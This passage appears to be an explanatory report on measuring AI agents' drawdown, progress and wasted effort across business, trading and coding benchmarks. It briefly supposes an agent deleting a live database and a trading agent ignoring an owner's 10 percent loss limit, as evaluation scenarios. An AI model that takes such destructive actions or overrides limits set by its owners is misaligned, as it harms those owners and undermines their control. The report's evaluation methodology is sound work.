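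That condition is hard to meet when the agent decides when to save its work. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long research and engineering tasks and scored the versions that each agent saved along the way. GLM-5.2 averaged 16 scored versions per run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.5. Both had meaningful score drops at a similar rate, about 7 percent, but Gemini had far fewer chances per run to show one. Its runs would look smoother even if its work were no steadier. Longer runs also give more chances for a deep fall, so comparisons need runs of equal length as well.

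### Dividing the gain by the fall

The *Calmar ratio* combines performance and risk in one number by dividing the annual rate of return by the maximum drawdown. If each of the three runs lasts a year, each has an annual return of 20 percent. Run B's ratio is then 20/50 = 0.4 and run C's is 20/40 = 0.5. Run A's ratio is undefined because its maximum drawdown is zero.

The ratio is already unreliable when the drawdown is small but not zero. If run A had fallen by 0.5 percent at one step, its ratio would be 40, and if it had fallen by 0.25 percent, the ratio would be 80. One misread price could cause that difference. An agent that earns 1 percent with a drawdown of 0.01 percent gets a ratio of 100, while one that earns 50 percent with a drawdown of 5 percent gets only 10.

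Changing the type of drawdown in the denominator can also change the ratio severalfold. Chekhlov and colleagues looked for the best mix of positions in 32 futures markets. Their best ratio was 7.4 with the maximum drawdown, 9.3 with the average of the worst 5 percent of drawdowns, and 36.8 with the average of all drawdowns. The return was close to 45 percent in all three cases.

When agents lose money, the ratio of return to maximum drawdown can rank runs in the wrong order. If two runs both lose 20 percent, but one has a maximum drawdown of 20 percent and the other 80 percent, their ratios are −1 and −0.25, so the run that fell much further scores higher. Reporting return and drawdown side by side avoids these problems and adds only one column.

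### Choosing what to track

Most agents have no bank balance, so the evaluator has to calculate drawdown from some other measure of value tracked over time. That measure must keep the same meaning throughout the run, or a drop in it may not reflect a real loss.

For a coding agent, the natural choice is the number of tests that pass. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave agents 100 tasks in which they maintain a real codebase for up to 20 rounds, with a fixed set of tests for each task. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. The benchmark rescales the number of passing tests n, using the starting number n₀ and the number n* that pass in the target version:

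a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

This puts progress and damage on a common scale from −1 to 1, but it distorts drawdown. Suppose 60 tests pass at the start and 100 in the target version. A fall from 80 passing tests to 60 lowers the score by 0.5, while a fall from 60 to 40 lowers it by only 0.33, though 20 tests are lost each time. The score also starts at 0, so a percentage fall from that level is undefined. The raw count of passing tests is a better value curve.

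Even the raw count of passing tests can hide damage, because an agent that breaks five tests while fixing eight appears to have improved by three. *EvoWeb* (2026) reruns old tests as agents extend web applications through a series of requests. It found that 5.2 percent of the tests that had passed earlier no longer did, while 29 percent of those that had failed now did better. The evaluator has to follow each test individually to separate the losses from the gains. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) does this for language models that update a memory as they work. It measures forgetting by subtracting the present accuracy on each task from the best past accuracy, then averaging the results. Each difference is the drawdown for one task, so progress on one task can't hide a loss on another.

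The tests must also cover what the agent builds during the run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives coding agents chains of requests and examines the places where new work broke old behaviour. In 1,251 of these places, tests that were supposed to keep passing failed. In 1,111 of them, the failures included hidden tests from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken something it had built itself. In only 126, the failures were limited to the original project's tests. A value curve based on the original tests would therefore have missed many of the falls. However, when tests are added during the run, the percentage passing drops even if nothing has broken. Counting the previously passing tests that now fail avoids this problem.

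For an agent that runs a live system, the curve could be the share of requests the service answers each minute, or the number of customer records that are intact. If an agent deletes a database and restores it an hour later, the number of intact records falls to zero and then recovers. Curves like these usually start at their ceiling, so the running peak never changes. The maximum drawdown is then the ceiling minus the worst state, and it gives the same ranking as the worst state itself. Drawdown depth adds information only when the value can rise above where it started. The time below the peak is still useful because it gives the length of the outage.

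Progress charts often plot the best score an agent has found so far, which never falls and so can't show a drawdown. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks this score. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, average it over the run for agents that repeatedly revise a harness, the software through which another model works. From Claude Opus 4.8's high average, they suggest that Opus finds good designs early and then often makes harmful changes. The high average supports an early peak, but it can't reveal harmful changes, because even a later revision that scored zero wouldn't lower it.

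The best score so far is still the right curve to use if the agent can always freely return to its best version, because a failed experiment then wastes only time. It is unsuitable when people depend on the current version, or when the agent may submit something worse than its best. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents often keep working after their first correct fix and sometimes break it with later edits.

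Some tasks, such as negotiating a contract or answering a day's email, have no natural curve. One option is to count milestones. *DynSTEER* (2026) builds a graph of milestones that allows several valid routes through a task. To get a drawdown from such a graph, the evaluator must count the milestones that still hold, since the number ever reached can't go down. Another option is to have a judge rate the state of the work at every step, but random errors make the peak too high and the minimum too low. Over 3,000 such ratings of a project whose quality never changes, the maximum drawdown would typically be between six and seven standard deviations of the error.

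If neither option works, it is better to report violations instead of drawdown. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting how often a run contains any violation, at which steps violations occur, and which tools or actions trigger them. These counts avoid relying on an invented scale, though they don't measure how much value the agent lost.

### Unreliable peaks and planned falls

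Critics in finance object that the maximum drawdown depends on only one peak and one trough. The textbook section *Drawdown Portfolios* calls it extremely sensitive, since a small change in the portfolio or the period can produce a completely different value. Chekhlov and colleagues share this objection and prefer to average the worst 5 or 10 percent of drawdowns. That average may still reflect a single slump, because the worst 5 percent of a 3,000-step run is 150 steps, which may all belong to the same one. *Drawdown Portfolios* warns that the average is also based on very few observations. In its test on 200 random selections of 50 US stocks, portfolios chosen to minimise drawdown did not seem to do better than one chosen to minimise variance.

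The objection is a good reason not to predict the next run from a single maximum drawdown, but a much weaker reason not to use that drawdown as a record of what happened. If a lender closes the account after a 50 percent fall, run B's owner loses the business at step 2, however unusual that step was. To make predictions, the evaluator needs many runs, and can then report CED or the whole range of maximum drawdowns.

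A second objection is that a lucky peak makes a sound run look risky. Sometimes the luck comes from measurement noise. *Evo-Bench* scores each revision on 160 validation tasks, few enough that chance alone can give a score a standard deviation of up to about 4 points. If an unchanged harness were scored 20 times, the best score could be 7 points too high on average, and every later score would look like a fall. Rescoring the best version and using only the new score as the peak removes this bias.

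In other cases, overvalued stock inflates the peak. If run B's 160 included unsold stock at an optimistic price, the drop to 80 may be mostly a correction of that price. Valuing stock at its cost, or at its current sale price if that is lower, keeps unrealized gains out of the peak.

Drawdown is harder to interpret when the peak was real. Run B and an account that goes 100, 100, 80, 100, 120 are identical from step 2 onwards, but run B has a drawdown of 80 and the other account only 20, because run B was richer at step 1. An owner who only needs to stay solvent has no reason to prefer the second account, so the worst state is a better metric for that owner. Drawdown still helps someone decide whether to trust the agent with more money. An agent that lost half the account in one step was taking large risks at that moment, and it may take them again when there is no earlier gain to absorb the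 loss.

A planned investment can also look like a loss. Suppose the value curve of run C counts only cash. The agent spends 40 on stock at the first step, then sells it in three equal lots for 20 each. Cash falls from 100 to 60 at the first step, a drawdown of 40 percent. If the evaluator adds the unsold stock at cost, the curve becomes 100, 100, 107, 113, 120 and the drawdown disappears. It may still be worth plotting cash separately, because an agent with plenty of stock can be unable to pay its rent.

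Programmers make similar investments when they take working code apart to reorganise it. Tests may fail for fifty steps during this work with good reason, and measuring drawdown after every edit would discourage the agent from doing it. The evaluator can avoid this by plotting test results only for the version that other people use, not for the agent's private copy.

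## What drawdown shows about AI agents running businesses and trading

A simulated business records the agent's money every day, so evaluators can plot its value over time without collecting extra data. Many business benchmarks rank agents only by the money left at the end. Drawdown is worth adding if it shows differences between agents that the final balance doesn't, and one recent benchmark publishes both measures for 18 models.

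### Drawdown beside closing assets

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each model 100,000 yuan and a simulated year in which to run up to four online stores. The agent researches the market, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds that overcharge, deliver too few goods or send defective ones. The agent pays for stock in full when it orders, but the revenue from a sale spends nine days in escrow and then stays in a platform wallet until the agent withdraws it. Fixed formulas set customer demand and supplier prices, so two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money.

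Each model ran the year five times. The ranking uses average closing assets, which include money in the bank, the wallet and escrow but not unsold stock. To measure solvency, Fan and colleagues divide each run's maximum drawdown in yuan by that run's highest assets, then average the five results. The table shows ten of the models, with amounts in thousands of yuan.

| Model | Closing assets | Drawdown / peak | Lowest bank balance | Bankrupt runs |
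|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 0.278 | 0.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 0.141 | 1.3 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 0.591 | −3.5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 0.130 | 11.1 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | 301 | 0.127 | 47.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.189 | 40.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 0.587 | −0.6 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 190 | 0.166 | 67.0 | 0 of 5 |
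| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 0.450 | 14.9 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 0.979 | −4.6 | 4 of 5 |

Dividing the fall by the peak is necessary because a larger business has more to lose. Fable 5's largest falls averaged 114,000 yuan, more than the 98,000 yuan for Qwen3.5-Plus, which went bankrupt in four out of five runs. But Fable 5 lost only 14 percent of its peak, while Qwen3.5-Plus lost 98 percent.

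Ranking the models by drawdown instead of closing assets changes their order considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol drops from first place to ninth and GPT-5.5 from third to sixteenth, while GLM 5.2 at high reasoning effort rises from sixth to first. Models with higher closing assets still tend to have smaller drawdowns. The rank correlation is 0.54 across all 18 models and 0.68 among the 14 that never went bankrupt, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

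Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a run that loses money has a drawdown at least as large as the loss. For models that lose money, drawdown adds little information beyond closing assets. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, lost 53 percent of its starting money on average and had an average drawdown of 58 percent.

Drawdown is more informative for models that make money. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash both finished with 190,000 yuan on average, and neither ever went bankrupt. But the DeepSeek model lost 17 percent of its peak, while the Gemini model lost 45 percent. A lender would want to know about that difference, which the closing balance and the number of bankruptcies don't show.

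GPT-5.6 Sol, the richest model, closed with 78 percent more money than Fable 5, the second richest, but it lost about twice as large a share of its peak. The difference in drawdown is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not a chance result of five runs. Dividing the year's gain by the drawdown puts the two models almost level, at 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 for Fable 5. An owner who can withstand a 28 percent fall should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fable 5 is the better choice if a lender would step in at 20 percent.

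### How much of the drawdown is bankruptcy

Five models lost more than half of their peak on average, and Fan and colleagues point out that these include all four models that ever went bankrupt. This is weak evidence that drawdown identifies fragile agents, because the averages include the bankrupt runs, and a bankrupt run loses nearly everything almost by definition. If two runs out of five lose everything, the average loss exceeds one half if the other three lose more than 17 percent. Ten of the 14 models that never went bankrupt lost more than that.

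GPT-5.5 shows how misleading the average can be. Two of its runs ended on day 17, each about 10,500 yuan in debt, before any revenue had arrived. In one of them, the agent had less than a day's operating costs left by 3 January. Since assets never rose above the starting 100,000 yuan, each of these runs lost about 110.5 percent of its peak. The other three runs must then have averaged

(5 × 0.591 − 2 × 1.105) / 3 ≈ 0.25.

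So the solvent runs lost about a quarter of their peak, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's runs did. The same calculation for closing assets gives about 1.18 million yuan per solvent run, which would put GPT-5.5 in second place. The published average of 0.591 doesn't describe any of GPT-5.5's five runs. In three of them it built a business worth more than a million yuan with moderate risk, and in the other two it became insolvent within three weeks.

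A fairer test is whether the drawdown in a model's surviving runs predicts that other runs will fail. If the bankrupt runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost everything, their surviving runs had drawdowns of about 31 percent and 48 percent respectively. Kimi K2.6 (38 percent), Gemini 3.5 Flash (45 percent) and Qwen3.6-Plus (58 percent) had comparable drawdowns but never went bankrupt. GPT-5.5's drawdown of 25 percent matches those of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which stayed solvent in every run. The test is weak because there are so few runs per model, but it doesn't suggest that drawdown predicts bankruptcy here.

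Which models fall above one half also depends on how the ratio is calculated. The benchmark keeps two slightly different daily histories of each run, and the published ratio takes the fall from one and the peak from the other. When Fan and colleagues took both from the same history, the order of the models hardly changed, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.450 to 0.502. That would put six models above one half, two of which never went bankrupt.

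It would be clearer to report the share of runs that went bankrupt separately from the drawdown of the runs that survived. GPT-5.5 would then have a bankruptcy rate of 40 percent and a drawdown of 25 percent among surviving runs. An owner could act on each number, for example by supervising the agent closely for the first three weeks.

### What the fall consists of

Unlike the usual percentage drawdown, the formula in E-Commerce Bench divides by the highest assets of the whole run, even if the agent reached them after the fall. Suppose an account goes from 100 to 40, then to 500, then to 470. The usual measure gives 60 percent, for the fall from 100 to 40. The benchmark's formula divides the same fall of 60 by the later peak of 500, which gives 12 percent. An agent that gambles nearly its whole stake early and wins can therefore finish the run with a low drawdown.

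The leading models came close to running out of cash. From a starting balance of 100,000 yuan, GPT-5.6 Sol's bank balance fell to an average low of 700 and Fable 5's to 1,300. GPT-5.6 Sol's account was overdrawn on seven mornings over its five years. In 49 of the 90 runs in the study, the bank balance was lowest in January, when a business has paid for stock but has hardly been paid yet. If an agent comes that close to ruin in January and then grows tenfold, its lowest bank balance will show the danger, but the drawdown ratio barely will.

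Leaving stock out of the assets has the opposite effect because buying goods then looks like a loss, as in the earlier cash-only version of run C. Such purchases probably explain most of GLM 5.1's drawdown. Its largest falls averaged 39,000 yuan, and its bank balance bottomed out at 57,300 on average, about 43,000 below the starting stake. A large first order of stock would produce both numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol's deepest falls must have come after the business had grown, because a loss of 28 percent from a peak of at least 1.4 million is roughly 400,000 yuan, four times the starting stake.

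Counting stock at cost would remove the falls caused by purchases but could hide real trouble. An agent that closes a store can sell its stock for only 10 percent of what it paid. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and spent three fifths of its money on stock. It sold 1,428 units in 130 days, placed half of its orders with fraudulent suppliers and went bankrupt in May. If its stock had been counted at cost, the business would have looked healthy in January. An evaluator can plot the results with and without stock at cost and look into any run where the two lines stay far apart for months.

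Total assets are also the wrong curve for predicting when this simulator will stop a run, because bankruptcy depends only on the bank balance. Seventeen of the 90 runs had at least one overdrawn morning, and ten of those runs ended in bankruptcy. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the agent could have covered the debt by withdrawing money it already had in its platform wallet. Total assets include the wallet, so drawdown calculated from them doesn't show this mistake.

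Drawdown also doesn't explain why money disappeared. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol paid fraudulent suppliers 689,000 yuan a year, or 18 percent of its spending on orders. Claude Opus 4.7 paid them about 400 yuan. Some of that money bought usable goods, so the payments overstate the loss. But knowing about these payments would help the owner of GPT-5.6 Sol's business more than knowing the drawdown, because they reveal a specific problem to fix.

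### Cash buffers, survival and growth

According to Fan and colleagues, a large cash buffer helps a model survive but limits its growth. Three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most had the smallest average buffers.

The claim about survival is almost certainly true in this simulator, because an agent with money in the bank can't go bankrupt. The claim about growth is weaker. The comparison covers only models that stayed solvent, so it leaves out the four for which a thin buffer ended badly. With them included, the models that let their balance fall to almost nothing finished first, second, third, ninth, fourteenth and eighteenth, so a thin buffer goes with both very good and very bad results. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the developers' own model, never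 let its bank balance go below zero, held a middling buffer and still finished fifth. Good traders may simply be able to use more of their cash. Testing whether the buffer itself limits growth would require running the same model with and without a minimum balance.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a second business simulation, shows the same tension more starkly. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with 1 million dollars and no customers, and its score is the company's cash at the end. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large customers and reads social media for complaints. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

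Sixteen models had three runs each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table covers seven of the models and a simple program that follows fixed rules.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived | Closing cash in best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 | $2.40 million |
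| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | 500 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 401 | $33,000 |
| Rule-based program | not given | 500 | $15.76 million |

Only the first three models ended any run with more money than they started with, and each of them also went bankrupt at least once. The three models that survived every run lost between 63 and 96 percent of their money even in their best run. Ranking by survival alone would put Kimi K2.6 above Fable 5, which few owners would accept. Ranking by closing cash in the best run ignores bankruptcies. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankrupt runs as zero lowers its result from 11.3 million dollars to an average of 3.8 million. Fable 5's failed run lasted 385 days, so a check after one year would have shown the company still in business.

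The results table has no drawdown column, but Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached 6.58 million dollars in the middle of a run and that its best completed run closed with 33,000 dollars. They don't make clear whether both figures come from the same run. If they do, that run lost 99.5 percent of its peak. If they don't, the run that reached the peak lost everything, because the model's other two runs went bankrupt. Either way, GPT-5.5 multiplied the company's money more than sixfold and then lost practically all of it, while the closing balance alone suggests a company that never grew. The difference matters because an agent that can't find customers needs better business skills, while one that builds up 6.58 million dollars and loses it could have done well if someone had stopped it in time.

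A company's bank balance can stay high after it loses all its customers and almost all its future income, so even a complete record of cash can fail to show the loss. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then lost all of it midway through the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Fable 5 still had some in the final week. A curve of monthly subscription revenue would show a 100 percent drawdown for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a failure if the owner wanted a working company, but it may not be if the owner wanted only the cash.

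The rule-based program uses no language model, yet it beat every model. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Its 15.76 million dollars is 25 percent more than Fable 5's best result. But Chen and colleagues found these settings by searching over many versions of the program and reporting the best, while each model had three attempts at an unfamiliar market. The result shows that a simple and steady policy can do well in this simulator, but not that someone could have written the policy before the first day. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* says the program beat "nearly all" the models, but it beat all of them in the July 2026 version of the results, so it helps to check which version a source uses.

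### A leaderboard of closing balances

Vending-Bench 2, the year-long vending-machine simulation, ranks models on their closing balance alone. Each run starts with 500 dollars. In late September 2026, the top of Andon Labs' leaderboard looked like this, with averages over five runs:

| Model | Closing balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
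| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± 1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± 787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± 1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± 1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± 373 |

The spreads indicate a little about risk. If one of a model's five runs had ended at zero, the standard error would be at least 22 percent of the average, and the standard deviation more than twice that. All ten spreads are below 22 percent of their averages, so no model had a run that ended with nothing, whether the spreads are standard errors or standard deviations. They don't show how close any run came to zero along the way.

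Andon Labs also publishes a chart of the balance over the year, but each line is the average of five runs, and averaging can hide a drawdown. Suppose the balance in one run goes 100, 200, 100, 200 and in another goes 100, 100, 200, 200. The average goes 100, 150, 150, 200 and never falls, even though the first agent lost half its money at one point. Drawdown therefore has to be calculated for each run before averaging, as it is in E-Commerce Bench.

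Several models appear in all three simulations, but their results are inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than five times Opus 4.7's closing balance, and its best run in CEO-Bench ended with 160 times as much cash as Opus 4.7. None of GPT-5.5's runs ended near zero in Vending-Bench 2, but it went bankrupt in two of five runs in E-Commerce Bench and two of three in CEO-Bench. The simulations differ in their tools, their memory systems and how quickly customers pay, so a model's drawdown in one is weak evidence of how it would handle money elsewhere. An owner whose customers pay slowly should test an agent under that condition.

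Each simulation may also be easier or harder than the market it imitates. All 90 runs of E-Commerce Bench simulated the same year, with storms and sales festivals on the same dates, and all the main runs of CEO-Bench used the same random seed. This makes the comparison between models fairer, since no model gets an easier year, but the results only show how the agents cope with one sequence of events in each benchmark.

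### What a few months of one market can show

Trading agents also have a natural value curve, which is the worth of their portfolio over time. Fan and colleagues mention two trading benchmarks that first appeared in 2025, *StockBench* and *When Agents Trade*, in which agents compete on cumulative return. Such tests can use real prices, so they don't depend on a simulator being realistic. But the evaluator has only one price history to test on, and the model may have been trained on it.

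A model whose training data includes last year's news may remember which shares went up. E-Commerce Bench has a mild form of this problem, and it uses invented names for sales festivals because a model that recognised China's largest one could set prices from memory instead of from evidence. Hiding company names and dates is less reliable with share prices, since a model might recognise a famous crash from the shape of the price curve. The dependable solution is to test the agent only on days after its training data ends, which usually leaves only a few months because developers replace their models so often.

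A few months is a very short time for judging an agent's drawdown. An agent with no skill might put all its money into a share index that has no trend and whose daily changes are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Over a quarter of 63 trading days, its maximum drawdown would average about 8 percent, and in nine quarters out of ten it would be between 4 and 15 percent. So if one agent has a 6 percent drawdown in spring and another has 12 percent in autumn, the whole difference could come from how the market moved in those periods. Losses in real markets tend to cluster, which makes the range even wider.

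Testing both agents in the same months solves that problem, but an agent can still roughly halve its drawdown just by keeping half its money in cash, without foreseeing a fall. Suppose an index goes 100, 110, 88, 99, a drawdown of 20 percent. A portfolio that starts with 50 in the index and 50 in cash goes 100, 105, 94, 99.5, a drawdown of 10.5 percent. A fair test therefore compares a cautious agent with a passive portfolio that has the same average share of its money in the market. If the agent's drawdown is much smaller than the portfolio's, it may have sold before the fall, which evaluators can check in its record of trades.

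Returns take even longer to judge. Suppose an agent really does beat the index by an average of 10 percentage points a year, which would be exceptional, and the daily gap between their returns has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The expected lead after a quarter is 2.5 points, but chance alone typically moves the gap by about 4 points. The expected lead would take around two and a half years to reach twice its standard error, and by then the model would be long out of date.

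Running the same agent a hundred times over the same spring shows how consistently it trades, but shows little about how it would do in other conditions, because every run faces the same prices. If prices rose that spring, a strategy that suits a rising market will look good every time. Simulations have a clear advantage here, because an evaluator can restart one with a different seed and get a different simulated year. The drawback is that the agent then faces the designer's idea of a market, and may do well by learning the simulation's quirks.

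A short live test can establish how the agent behaves. Over three months it may make thousands of decisions, and the evaluator can see how much it borrowed, how much it put into a single share, and whether it bought more of a falling share to win back a loss. If the owner set a limit, such as selling everything after a fall of 10 percent, the evaluator can check the log to see whether the agent obeyed it. A single breach proves that the agent can ignore the limit, even if the trade made money. A test in which the portfolio never fell by 10 percent proves much less, because the agent never had to decide whether to sell.

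## Progress, recovery and wasted effort along the way

Drawdown doesn't measure wasted effort, because an agent can waste most of a run without losing anything. Suppose two agents in a simulated house each have to put a clean, dry mug on a desk within 12 steps. The evaluator sets four *milestones*, intermediate results that mark progress: the agent has picked up a dirty mug, washed it, dried it and put it on the desk. The shortest known solution takes 6 steps.

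The direct agent follows that solution. The looping agent does the same for three steps, then opens and closes an empty cupboard three times in search of a towel. It finally notices the towel beside the sink and finishes at step 12. If p(t) is the share of milestones reached after step t, the two progress curves are:

- direct agent: 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, and 1 at every later step
- looping agent: 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1

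The *area under the progress curve*, with a limit of H steps, is

A = (1/H) × the sum, for t from 0 to H − 1, of [p(t) + p(t + 1)] / 2.

*Step efficiency* is the length of the shortest known solution divided by the number of steps the agent used. It is 0 for a failed run and is capped at 1 if the agent finds a shorter solution. The *repeated-state rate* is the share of steps that return the agent to a state it has already visited.

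| Measure | Direct agent | Looping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | yes | yes |
| Milestones reached | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Step efficiency | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Area under the progress curve | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Repeated-state rate | 0% | 42% |

Any two successful runs reach the same number of milestones, so counting milestones is mainly useful for comparing failures. Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

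The area also depends on when the agent wastes time. If the looping agent had opened and closed the cupboard before touching the mug, its area would drop from 0.50 to 0.25, while its efficiency and repeated-state rate would stay the same. This difference matters only if unfinished work has value, as when someone may interrupt the agent and use what it has done so far.

### What the area adds to a success rate

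*TIDE* (2026) applies the area measure to whole sets of tasks. Its curve, P(t), plots the share of tasks a model has solved within t turns. The paper covers 17 language models in five text environments: stacking blocks, crossing a frozen lake with holes, sudoku, household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

The paper proves that this area can separate models with equal final success rates. Let δ(k) be the share of tasks that the model first solves between turns k and k + 1. The final success rate is the plain sum of the δ(k), so their order doesn't matter. The area is a weighted sum,

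(1/H) × the sum of (H − k − ½) × δ(k),

in which earlier gains have larger weights. If a model solves a tenth of the tasks at turn 5 instead of turn 15, with a limit of 20 turns, its success rate is unchanged and its area rises by 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.05. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7 percent of the tasks, but their areas were 0.590 and 0.629.

However, the same formula shows that the area only combines two simpler numbers. If a model's successful runs take s turns on average, then

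area = success rate × [1 − (s − ½)/H].

With ALFWorld's limit of 60 turns, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 16.6 turns per solved task and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13.7. Reporting the success rate and the average number of turns would give the same information, be easier to read and avoid misleading ties. In the same environment, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.7 percent of the tasks and GLM-4-32B solved 37.9 percent, yet both had an area of 0.290 because gpt-oss-120b took about 26 turns per success and GLM-4-32B about 15. An owner who doesn't mind waiting would want gpt-oss-120b, since it solves a third more tasks.

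*TIDE* describes a model as improving during the run if its curve, P(t), keeps rising. On the frozen lake, GLM-4-32B was no better than Qwen3-4B-Instruct in the early turns but finished ahead, at 67 percent to 59 percent. Such a rise is weak evidence of learning, because P(t) can't fall and would also rise for an agent that guessed blindly with the same chance of success at every turn.

A better test in the paper compares each model's area with and without access to earlier turns. In ALFWorld, hiding the history reduced almost every model's area to about zero, as expected, since an agent there needs to remember where it has seen things. In the three puzzle environments, the current position contains everything the agent needs. Access to the history still usually helped, but it lowered the area in 11 of 51 combinations of model and puzzle. *TIDE* calls this harm widespread, but only four of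 the drops exceeded 5 points, and with 100 tasks per puzzle, most of the others could be due to chance. Phi-4-reasoning's loss of 22 points on the frozen lake is too large to dismiss as chance. Most of the benefit of memory came from the last five turns.

### Counting loops

*TIDE*'s *loop ratio* is stricter than the repeated-state rate. It counts an action only if it belongs to a cycle that repeats the one immediately before it. When the looping agent first opens and closes the cupboard, it learns that the cupboard is empty, so those two actions don't count. The next four do, which gives a ratio of 4/12, or 33 percent.

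Mistral-7B spent 63 percent of its actions on the frozen lake in such loops, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemini models never exceeded 1 percent in any of the five environments. *TIDE* reports that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but its results include exceptions. On the frozen lake, for example, the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Instruct spent 38 percent of its actions in loops, compared with 32 percent for the 4-billion version. None of these models is recent, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the agents of late 2026 loop.

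The paper also analysed recorded runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. UI-TARS-72B had an area of 0.26 in runs without loops and 0.05 in runs with them. Preventing loops would not necessarily close this gap, because hard tasks cause both loops and failures. Failing runs also usually last longer, which gives the agent more chances to loop.

Repetition can also be appropriate. An agent that checks every minute whether a long calculation has finished returns to the same state each time, and one that rereads a contract before sending it lowers its step efficiency. Evaluators should decide which actions count as waiting or checking before they rank agents by repeated states or step efficiency.

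### Three scores for research agents

Milestones and loops are harder to define in research, where nobody knows the solution in advance. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues instead build their measures from the scores of the versions each agent saved. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor program, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. An automatic check scores each version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Seven models each attempted all 36 tasks three times, for a total of 756 runs.

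The first measure, *solution framing*, is close to an area under the progress curve. Let h(i) be the best score among the first i saved versions. The measure averages h separately over versions 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, then averages the three results. If a run has fewer than 20 versions, its last value of h fills the remaining places.

*Execution* measures whether the agent's changes work. A version that doesn't run or gives incorrect results scores 0. A working version scores 1 if no builds failed before it, 0.85 after one failed build, 0.7 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.5 after four or more.

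*Feedback control* covers how well the agent keeps its gains and repairs its losses. *Retention* is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. A setback is a drop of more than 0.01 between versions. If the score falls from p to d, and the best it later regains is b (at most p) after L further versions, the recovery score is

(b − d) / (p − d) × 1/L.

A further discount of at most half applies if the agent tested extra candidates between saved versions. Feedback control is the average of retention and recovery, or retention alone if the run had no setback.

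The three accounts that ended at 120 illustrate the calculation, with the discount left out. Run C fell from 100 to 60 and returned to 100 two steps later. Its recovery is 1 × ½ = 0.5, its retention is 1 and its feedback control is 0.75. Run B fell from 160 to 80 and regained half the loss in two steps. Its recovery is 0.25, its retention is 120/160 = 0.75 and its feedback control is 0.5. Run A never fell, so it scores 1.

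The table gives the results for four of the seven models. Recovery is an average over runs that had a setback.

| Model | Final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control | Recovery | Saved versions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.71 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.61 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
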